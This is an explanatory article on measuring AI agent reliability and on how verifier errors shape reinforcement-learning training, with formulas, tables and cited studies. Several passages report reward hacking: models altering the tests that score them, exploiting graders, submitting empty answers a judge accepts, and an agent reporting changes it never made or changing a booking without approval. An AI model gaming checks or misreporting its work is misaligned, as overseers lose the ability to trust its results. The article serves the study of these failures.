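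A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes exactly half the time. The first imaginary agent would score 1. The second would score close to 0 over many attempts. But with five runs per task, as in the Princeton study, it would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and often split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by chance.

By design, the measure gives the highest score to tasks an agent fails every time. On the Thinkingbox tasks, Astra would score at least 0.75, and much of that would come from the 147 tasks it never solved, so a company would have to read the score alongside accuracy. An early preprint of the Princeton paper contained a mistake in this calculation, so older figures may not match the current ones.

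For predictability, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They sort the N answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|.$$

Here B is the number of groups, n_b is the number of answers in group b, ȳ_b is the group's success rate, and c̄_b is its average confidence. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks but solves 70% of them, and reports 50% confidence on another 40 tasks and solves half. Only the first group is off, by 0.2, and it makes up 60% of the tasks, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88.

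An agent can be well calibrated without helping a company decide which results to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds on 70% of tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. A second measure, discrimination, is the share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. With good discrimination, staff could review only the results the agent was least confident about.

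The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that broke a rule on 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, would score 0.99. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare disaster. Even the separate safety score can mislead, since an agent that scores 0.99 might be issuing large refunds to the wrong people.

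### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench after removing flawed ones, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also tested them with rephrased requests, reformatted data and simulated tool faults.

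Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and very little on GAIA. Agents still often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next, even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero wherever a model allowed it. Even at that setting, slight numerical differences on the servers can change an answer. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most models, which is one reason not to compare the two studies' results directly.

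Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways. Models with a separate reasoning stage were generally more reliable than those without one.

Calibration improved clearly in newer models. Discrimination also improved on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A newer agent may therefore estimate how often it fails more accurately without being better at identifying the failures. Newer models also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

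Agents had more trouble with rephrased requests than with tool faults. The rephrased requests included typing mistakes, abbreviations and casual wording, as real users' messages do. Models differed widely in how well they handled them. Most models handled the simulated faults almost perfectly, but the test may have been too easy. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. In their published pseudocode, the software, not the agent, then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. If the test ran this way, only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent.

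### Objections to separate reliability measures

Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models will make these measures unnecessary only if they reach perfect accuracy, which would make them automatically consistent, and that current agents are far from reaching it. The range of possible pass^20 values at a given average success rate shows how close an agent would have to be. If each task has a fixed success rate and attempts are independent, pass^20 is lowest when all tasks are equally hard and highest when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others.

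| pass@1 | Lowest possible pass^20 | Highest possible pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 90% | 12% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

An average score of 90% is almost no guide to repeated success, while a score of 99.9% is a nearly complete one, at least for these tasks. Even then, accuracy under normal conditions wouldn't show what happens when a user words the request differently.

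Reliability may no longer lag as badly as the Princeton results suggest. The study predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had by far the highest numbers of perfect tasks on Thinkingbox. Opus 5 had 241, up from 70 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Astra had 231, up from 128 for GPT-5.4. Progress wasn't steady, since GPT-5.6-sol had only 82. Astra had more perfect tasks than GPT-5.4 despite a lower pass@1, so consistency can improve without a rise in average accuracy.

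Such an improvement could also be hard to see in the overall Princeton score, which gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness. Outcome consistency is one of three equal parts of consistency, so if it rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changed, the overall score would rise by only 0.04.

Another part of consistency is whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order, and variation in this is often harmless. A hotel guest doesn't care whether the agent checks the booking or the support ticket first, so the Thinkingbox verifier doesn't check the order. Varying its actions can help an agent get around an unexpected obstacle, but it also makes the agent's work harder to audit, which may matter to a bank. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a company can leave this measure out when variety is useful, as in brainstorming.

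The limited range of tests is a more serious problem. With 26 airline tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points if the agent attempts each task once. Repeated attempts remove only part of that error. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a web page that accompanies the study, reports that the same agent's scores varied substantially between the two benchmarks. An agent's reliability on airline bookings is therefore a poor predictor of its reliability on open-ended research.

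Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents don't yet fit this definition, because the mix of tasks and the conditions aren't fixed and people don't fully agree on what counts as a failure. Neither their scores nor pass^20 is an estimate of the failure rate a company should expect in use.

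The study also used only one harness for each benchmark. A different harness could make the same model more dependable, for example by rereading a booking after each change and comparing it with the traveller's request. That check would have caught an agent that reported a change it never made, but not the agent that changed the $1,450 booking without approval, because the new booking matched the request.

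## What errors in the verifier do to training

A verifier mistake that would make one benchmark score slightly wrong becomes a reward in training, and the algorithm makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. The harm depends less on how often the verifier is wrong than on whether its mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn.

### Random mistakes

Let a be the false acceptance rate, r the false rejection rate, and c an attempt's true result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the mistakes have nothing to do with an attempt's content, the expected reward is

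$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid c] = a + (1 - r - a)\,c.$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of verifier errors from the rate at which wrong attempts are accepted (a) and the rate at which correct ones are rejected (r). With a = 0.1 and r = 0.2, wrong attempts earn 0.1 on average and correct ones 0.8. The errors shrink the difference from 1 to 0.7, but training still favors correct attempts. When a + r reaches 1, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and above 1 wrong attempts earn more on average than correct ones.

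GRPO changes this because it normalizes the rewards within each group. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant a, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which also depends on the mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts becomes

$$\frac{1 - r - a}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = a + (1 - r - a)\,p,$$

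where p is the agent's true success rate and q is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. The table uses this formula to show how much of the error-free gap remains with two kinds of verifier.

| True success rate | Verifier accepts 30% of wrong attempts | Verifier rejects 30% of correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 84% |
| 10% | 43% | 82% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 90% | 82% | 43% |
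| 99% | 84% | 15% |

If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, every entry would be 70%. False acceptances make those rewards vary more, which shrinks the large advantage GRPO gives a rare success, so they do the most damage on tasks the agent rarely solves. False rejections do the most damage on tasks the agent nearly always solves, and an agent has to improve on those tasks to become dependable.

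Normalization also cancels the obvious correction. A developer who knows a and r could subtract a from each reward and divide by 1 − r − a, which gives the right reward on average. But this only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalization undoes both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after normalization. The benefit of correcting can be small. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), a correction for the mistakes of a trained reward model raised one small model's accuracy on coding problems from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

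### Training with deliberate mistakes

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the verifier's verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. Each result below is an average of five runs.

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | a + r | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
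| 0% | 0% | 0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.3 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.1 | 0.2% |

The model barely improved when a + r was 1 and lost almost all its ability when the sum was 1.1. At a sum of 0.7, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections, as the formula predicts for a model that fails most problems. At a success rate of 12.8%, the formula predicts that 52% of the usual gap remains with the false rejections and 23% with the false acceptances.

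According to the theory, mistakes below the threshold slow training without lowering the level it eventually reaches. The experiment can't confirm this, because it stopped after 1,410 steps with every noisy run still behind. If training includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, however, the theory predicts that noisy runs will settle at a lower level, however long they last.

How errors are distributed within a group also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In one version, they reversed every verdict in some of the groups. Reversing up to 20% of groups left the average validation reward within one point of the 0.890 reached without errors, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two points. With only 90 validation problems and a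 few runs per setting, the data are also consistent with a loss of nearly three points at 20%.

Reversing the verdicts on individual attempts did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the final reward was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups and 0.884 without mistakes. Reversing a whole group reverses its advantages, so at 10%, groups that push the model in the right direction outnumber those that push it in the wrong one by nine to one. If every attempt in a group failed, reversing them all still leaves the rewards identical to each other, and the model learns nothing from the group. If the verifier instead has a 10% chance of misjudging each attempt, 57% of groups with eight failed attempts end up with mixed rewards, and the model trains on differences caused only by the verifier's errors.

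Some models tolerate much less. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. For Llama, a + r was only 0.6, so keeping the sum below 1 doesn't guarantee that a model will learn.

### Wrong answer keys

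If the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts the same wrong one every time the question comes up in training.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that at least 16% were correct. When trained only on truly wrong labels, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct ones. It scored about the same when any answer in the right format earned a reward, so it had learned nothing useful from the wrong labels. Smaller shares of wrong labels also lowered the score, starting with a drop of about 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

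Zhu and Kang found a similar loss from human errors. They found mistakes in 62% of 600 tasks in which a model translates a question into a database query. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original tasks gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on corrected ones. The models could run their queries and revise them over several turns, which makes this the closest of these experiments to agent training. A noise correction of the kind Cai and colleagues propose gave no consistent improvement.

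Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sound more optimistic in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They replaced correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse results when 50% or more were wrong. Part of the disagreement arises because Rahman and colleagues emphasize whether a model still improves, while Zhu and Kang measure how far it falls short of a model trained on correct labels, and a model can improve and still fall short.

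For Llama on mathematics, the training reward rose almost identically regardless of the share of wrong answers, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the problem. After further pretraining on mathematics and supervised training on worked solutions, however, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved even with 70% of the answers wrong.

The effect of a wrong label should also depend on whether the model ever gives that answer, which is how *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) classifies wrong labels. If the model never produces the wrong answer, every attempt fails and GRPO has nothing to learn from. If the label matches one of the model's usual mistakes, training reinforces the mistake. Unlikely labels can still do harm. In Zhu and Kang's runs, training with random numbers as answers left the model 6.7% to 27.8% below its starting accuracy.

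### Mistakes that an agent can learn to cause

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and the verifier accepts all the correct ones plus ten wrong ones. If 300 attempts are correct, then 300 of the 310 accepted attempts are correct (97%). If only one attempt is correct, then one of the 11 accepted attempts is correct (9%). The false acceptance rate is similar in both cases (1.4% and 1.0%), but in the second case most of the behaviour that training reinforces is wrong.

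The damage is limited if the ten wrong attempts have nothing in common, because similar attempts will usually fail next time. It is much greater if they share a feature that the verifier always accepts, because each then receives the same reward as a correct attempt, and on the hard task they outnumber correct attempts ten to one. In Rad and colleagues' model, the most common of several equally rewarded behaviours gradually replaces the others. They apply this to different correct solutions, but the same mathematics holds for a wrong solution that always passes.

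Li and colleagues left out tasks that the agent rarely passed, which reduces the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. If the verifier accepts at least 8% of attempts at a task, and 1% of all attempts are wrong but accepted, at least seven in eight accepted attempts are right.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and learnable mistakes. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums with decimals, starting from about 20% accuracy, and added mistakes to an otherwise exact checker. Random mistakes mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English also mostly delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally, while OLMo learned to get past the language detector.

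False acceptances were worse. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, and learning stalled. In two other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* lists a final accuracy of 64.3% when that word was a polite opening and 0.6% when it was programming-related, compared with 85.6% with the exact checker.

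The two words led to different results because they came with different behaviour. The model could add the polite word to an otherwise correct solution, but the programming word led it to write code it couldn't run and invent the output. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested many short phrases. Rewarding a phrase that was common at the start and usually appeared in wrong answers made the model collapse. If the phrase usually appeared in correct answers, learning tended to stall. Rare phrases that usually appeared in wrong answers disappeared.

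A verifier that accepted close but wrong answers on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors before training than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse. The one-sided errors apparently taught them to guess consistently too high or too low.

Learnable false rejections can also do lasting harm when combined with false acceptances. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. The two error rates (a + r) summed to at most 0.65, yet average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. A correction based on the false rejection rate raised accuracy to 31.9%, so the training data was still useful.

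### How different verifiers err

The usual direction of error depends on what a verifier checks. The examples below come from *Checking the Checkers*.

| Verifier | Usual mistake | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rule | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | Rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones |
| Unit tests | Accept code with faults that they don't exercise | About 80 times as many tests lowered HumanEval scores by up to 19% to 29% |
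| Final-state check or similar script | Accepts the right result reached in the wrong way | Thirteen frontier models exploited scripted graders of tool use at rates from 0% to 22.3% |
| Trained reward model | Varies with its training | One accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones |
| Language-model judge | Accepts plausible wrong answers | Accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500 |

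When a language model writes the unit tests, they often reject correct code. In one audit, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference fix. Final-state checks can also reject valid results that their writers didn't expect, and they may ignore what the agent told the user, as they do on most Thinkingbox tasks.

By the formula for random mistakes, the exact-match rule in the table keeps 90% of the signal and the language-model judge keeps 50%. Cai and colleagues' training results match this ranking. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with a rule and to 29.6% with a judge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average rose from 12.6% to 15.9% with the rule but fell to 8.7% with the judge. Random mistakes at these rates should only have slowed learning, so the judge's mistakes probably followed a pattern.

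Training results can depend heavily on the quality of the judge. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. Training reached a peak validation reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 when the tests were actually run. They trained only once with each judge.

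Long agent attempts are harder to judge than short answers. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks. Ordinary scoring, which uses only the model's most likely score, produced ties 27% of the time. Using the model's probabilities for 20 possible scores instead of one raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. When used as a GRPO reward for mathematics, these finer scores made learning only about 1.1 times as efficient.

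Adding a second judge may not help much. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several models whether a news article supported a summary of it. The models matched human labels 70% to 74% of the time. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

### From over-optimized reward models to reward hacking

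Researchers met this problem long before they trained language-model agents. Gehrmann recounts that in the 2010s they rewarded text generators for sharing words with a reference text, and the models learned to use the right words in sentences that didn't read properly. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied over-optimization of trained reward models, where the reward keeps rising after the quality it stands for starts to fall. They worked out formulas for how the effect grows as training moves the model further from its starting point.

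More recent studies have found the same gap between reward and quality in reasoning models. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study by Agrawal and colleagues, who rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model with scores from a second model built to judge individual reasoning steps. The first model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Exact rules can also fail if they check the wrong thing. In a study of logic puzzles by Helff and colleagues, the checker tested only the final labels, not the general rule the model was supposed to find, and the reward and the true score began to diverge after about 250 training steps.

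Rates of reward hacking vary widely, even between models in the same experiment. Khalifa and colleagues gave models coding tasks in which the models could alter the tests that scored them. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. Six models first received supervised training on examples, only 1.2% of which contained such cheating, and two of these six began to cheat within 100 steps. At its peak, cheating appeared in 80% to 90% of attempts.

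A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong work doesn't always lead to reward hacking. In one experiment with incomplete Python tests, the training reward was 8.4 points too high, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed and false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. The models apparently found no general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

The survey found no study of how verifier errors affect the training of agents that use tools. It found only measurements on finished models, such as the rates of 0% to 22.3% in the table. During training, an agent can try many ways around a check and keep those that work. For example, Composer, a production system, deliberately made invalid tool calls to avoid low rewards. A low rate in a finished model therefore doesn't show that the same grader is safe to train against.

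### What stronger checks change

Closing specific loopholes in verifiers has worked well, even though making verifiers more accurate has brought only small gains. In the evaluation of tool-using models, tighter graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing how many tasks the models solved. By contrast, replacing a standard mathematics checker with a much more accurate one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. If a model hasn't learned to exploit the old checker, most of the errors that a better checker removes were only slowing its training.

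Strengthening a judge can prevent training from collapsing, but the judge can still be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* describes ten training runs on mathematics with a language-model judge. Five collapsed, mostly because the model being trained had learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. Training the judge further on known weaknesses reduced its false acceptances from an average of 655 per run to 42 and prevented these collapses. But a new search for weaknesses still found inputs that the strengthened judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

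An exact checker can also help if a developer can run it only some of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed checker with an exact one. Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to fix most of the stalled runs, but preventing the worst collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the models kept the planted behaviour and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then accepted every answer, so the models learned about arithmetic only from the steps with the exact checker.

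## How to measure a verifier before relying on it

Researchers who study faulty checkers usually know how faulty the checkers are, because they added the mistakes themselves or had an exact checker for comparison. A developer whose verifier grades office work or web tasks does not have this information, and has to estimate the verifier's errors by comparing its grades with careful human judgements of real attempts.

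### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a verifier rejects 5% of correct attempts (r = 0.05) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (a = 0.20). The amount of wrong work it accepts depends on how often the agent succeeds.

| Agent's true success rate | Verifier's accuracy | Attempts accepted | Wrong work among accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 57.5% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 27.5% | 65.5% |

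The error rates are the same in every row. If a company validates the verifier on easy tasks and then uses it on tasks that the agent solves half the time, the share of wrong work rises more than sevenfold, while accuracy falls by only six points. Even a useless verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate for the first agent. A developer who knows a and r separately can calculate the share of wrong work for any success rate.

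### Defining success and labelling attempts

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they validated their Universal Verifier. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent completed a task in a web browser, based on screenshots and a log of the agent's actions.

They began by defining a successful attempt as one where a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rounding $5.95 to $6 is acceptable, but buying a warranty that the user didn't ask for is a failure. They scored the quality of the agent's work separately, so an agent that stops at a login page can get full marks for quality and still fail the task. Without rules like these, two people can agree on everything that happened in an attempt and still label it differently.

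Outside labellers then judged 106 attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Each labeller first practised on ten attempts with known answers. At least two people judged each attempt without seeing the verifier's verdict, and a third broke ties. The labellers then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and could change their judgments.

Labellers changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly right. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly, so a labeller first judged it a success, but a cheaper car was visible in the results.

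Seeing the verdict can also make people defer to it, which would make the verifier look better than it is. Before the labellers saw the verdicts, the verifier had rejected 62% of the attempts they considered successful, and afterwards the figure was 35%. The actual false rejection rate may well lie between the two. A safer procedure is to collect blind labels first, then give each disagreement to another reviewer, who sees the arguments for both sides without knowing which came from the verifier. That reviewer should also check some attempts on which the labeller and verifier agreed, since both can be wrong.

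Existing labels also need checking. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 attempts that people had labelled as successes in another benchmark and judged eight to be failures.

The labelled sample has to include both accepted and rejected attempts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a human audit of the test scripts for OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The audit found no false acceptances, but among the attempts the scripts had rejected, one reviewer identified 37 successes and another identified 35, with 34 in common. An audit of accepted attempts alone would have missed all of these errors.

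The final estimate should also come from cases that played no part in building the verifier. Rosset and colleagues developed their verifier over 32 experiments on a set of 140 attempts. Its false acceptance rate was 1% on that set and 8% on the 106 attempts labelled by outsiders. The tasks and labellers also differed, so tuning to the first set may explain only part of the rise. The verifier's agreement with people varied noticeably even between runs with identical prompts, so a developer who keeps the best of many versions will partly be selecting a lucky run.

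### When labellers disagree

Percentage agreement can mislead in the same way as accuracy, as it did for the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators rejected almost everything. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people who labelled errors in agents' attempts agreed 86.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.472. The formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement.

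A verifier can be judged by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two people labelled whether an agent had lost control of its task in 185 attempts, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.751. GPT-5.6-sol's kappa with each of them was about 0.63, so it was a somewhat worse labeller than a second person. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people (kappa 0.58) about as well as people agree with each other (0.53 to 0.57). But they also report a kappa of only 0.39 between the verifier and the blind labels, which supports a weaker conclusion.

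Even a few labelling mistakes can badly distort the false acceptance rate when the agent is good. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the labellers wrongly fail 3% of its correct attempts, with no other mistakes. They then label 12.7% of all attempts as failures, made up of the 10% that are wrong and 2.7% that are correct. The verifier accepts most of those correct attempts, so its false acceptance rate appears to be 36% when it is really 20%. Experts also make this kind of mistake, or at least disagree about standards. The code maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

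### What the labels cost

To estimate a false acceptance rate to within d, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

$$m_0 = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{d^2}$$

wrong attempts. For a = 20% and d = 5 points, this is 246. The developer doesn't know in advance which attempts are wrong, so if one in ten fails, people have to review about 2,460. At ten minutes each, that is 410 hours of work before anyone labels an attempt twice. The false rejection rate is far cheaper to measure. If r is 5%, estimating it to within 5 points takes 73 correct attempts, which the same agent produces in about 81 tries.

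Reviewing mainly rejected attempts doesn't help find false acceptances, which are by definition among the accepted ones. In this example, even the best mix of accepted and rejected attempts reduces the number of reviews by only about 15%. Allowing a margin of 10 points reduces it much more, to about 620 reviews, because only 62 wrong attempts are needed.

A developer could also collect failures by using a weaker agent or harder tasks. This takes little effort, but the verifier may detect those failures more or less reliably than the ones that occur in use.

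All these figures assume independent attempts. If a verifier applies the wrong requirements to a task, it will probably misjudge most attempts at that task, and twenty labels from it may provide little more information than one. *AlphaDiana* accounts for this by resampling whole problems, with all their attempts, to calculate margins of error. Labeling one attempt at each of many tasks is usually better.

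### Correcting the success rate

Once the two error rates are known, they can turn the share of attempts that the verifier passes, q, into an estimate of the agent's true success rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{q - a}{1 - r - a}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. With the error rates above, a pass rate of 65% is corrected to (0.65 − 0.20)/0.75, or 60%.

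Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add the uncertainty. If the verifier judges n unlabelled attempts, and people have labelled m₀ wrong and m₁ correct ones, then approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \hat p^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(1-r-a)^2}.$$

With 1,000 unlabelled attempts and 100 labelled attempts of each kind, the standard error is 3.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. A developer who ignored the verifier's errors would report 65%, with an interval of 62% to 68% that excludes the corrected estimate of about 60%. Even an unlimited number of automatic verdicts would leave a margin of error of 5.4 points, because the uncertainty in a and r would remain.

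The false acceptance term is weighted by (1 − p̂)², which is small for a good agent. Estimating an agent's average success rate therefore takes far fewer labels than estimating the verifier's false acceptance rate. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels between correct and wrong attempts. For a pass rate of 87.5% and the same error rates, the rule gives about 3.5 correct attempts for each wrong one.

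The correction breaks down as r + a approaches 1. With both rates at 40%, the denominator is 0.2, and any error in the pass rate is multiplied by five. The formula can also give impossible answers. If a is 20% and the verifier passes only 15% of attempts, the corrected success rate is about −7%. This can happen by chance in small samples, but in large ones it means the measured error rates don't apply to these attempts.

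Sometimes the verifier isn't worth using for this purpose. Lee and colleagues compared the correction with asking people to label a random sample and reporting the share that succeeded. If the two error rates are equal, the correction can be more precise only when each is below about 15%. With both at 5%, it is more precise only for success rates between about 6% and 94%, which excludes the most dependable agents. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

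### Combining a few human labels with many automatic verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels in a different way. People label a random sample of n attempts, and the verifier judges those and N others. If h is a human label and v the verifier's verdict, each either 1 or 0, the estimate is

$$\hat p_{PP} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i - \lambda v_i\right).$$

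Suppose people pass 118 of 200 labelled attempts (59%), while the verifier passes 132 of them (66%). The verifier also passes 65% of 5,000 unlabelled attempts. With λ = 1, the estimate is 65% minus the 7-point gap between the verifier and the people on the labelled attempts, or 58%. A smaller λ gives the verifier less influence, and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. Apart from small-sample effects, choosing λ from the data makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone, even if the verifier is bad.

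The correction matters in practice. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, also calculated intervals from automatic predictions without correcting for their errors. Those intervals missed the true value in all of the paper's applications.

How much work the verifier saves depends on how closely its verdicts track the human labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show for comparisons of translation systems that, when unlabelled cases are plentiful, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences. The same rule applies to a single success rate. For the verifier with a = 20% and r = 5%, it gives:

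| Agent's true success rate | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 60% | 59% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 99% | 10% |

When an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts, an estimate of its success rate from 200 human labels has a margin of error of 6.8 points, which falls to 4.3 points with the verifier's help. When the agent succeeds on 99%, the verifier hardly helps, because most of the attempts it rejects are correct. A better agent therefore requires a better verifier to reduce the number of human labels needed by the same amount.

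Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) refined the method in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* by dividing the cases into groups and sampling from each, which can narrow the interval considerably. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) refines it by including the judge's two error rates in the estimate, and can let those rates differ between parts of the test set. For hotel tasks, a developer might separate simple questions from booking changes, since a verifier may be good at one and poor at the other.

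*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The correction is safer when the success rate changes after labelling. Suppose the agent succeeded on 60% of the labelled attempts and the verifier passed 65% of them, but the agent now succeeds 80% of the time. If the verifier's two error rates stay the same, it passes 80% of the new attempts. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 subtracts the old 5-point difference and gives 75%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer, 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason. Prediction-powered inference is better when people can label a random sample of the attempts being evaluated.

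### A verifier tested on one agent and used on another

Old labels are reusable only if a and r stay the same, and both often change with the agent. Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier to the verifiers supplied with three web benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, the supplied verifier accepted 23% of Fara-7B's failures and 49% of GPT-5's. On WebTailBench, the figures were 25% and 49%. The Universal Verifier, not human labelers, determined which runs were failures, so its errors may explain part of the difference between the agents.

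In the Online-Mind2Web results, the supplied verifier passed 62.0% of GPT-5's attempts, while the Universal Verifier passed 48.6%. Correcting the 62.0% with the error rates measured on Fara-7B (a = 23%, r = 17%) would move the score in the wrong direction, to 65%.

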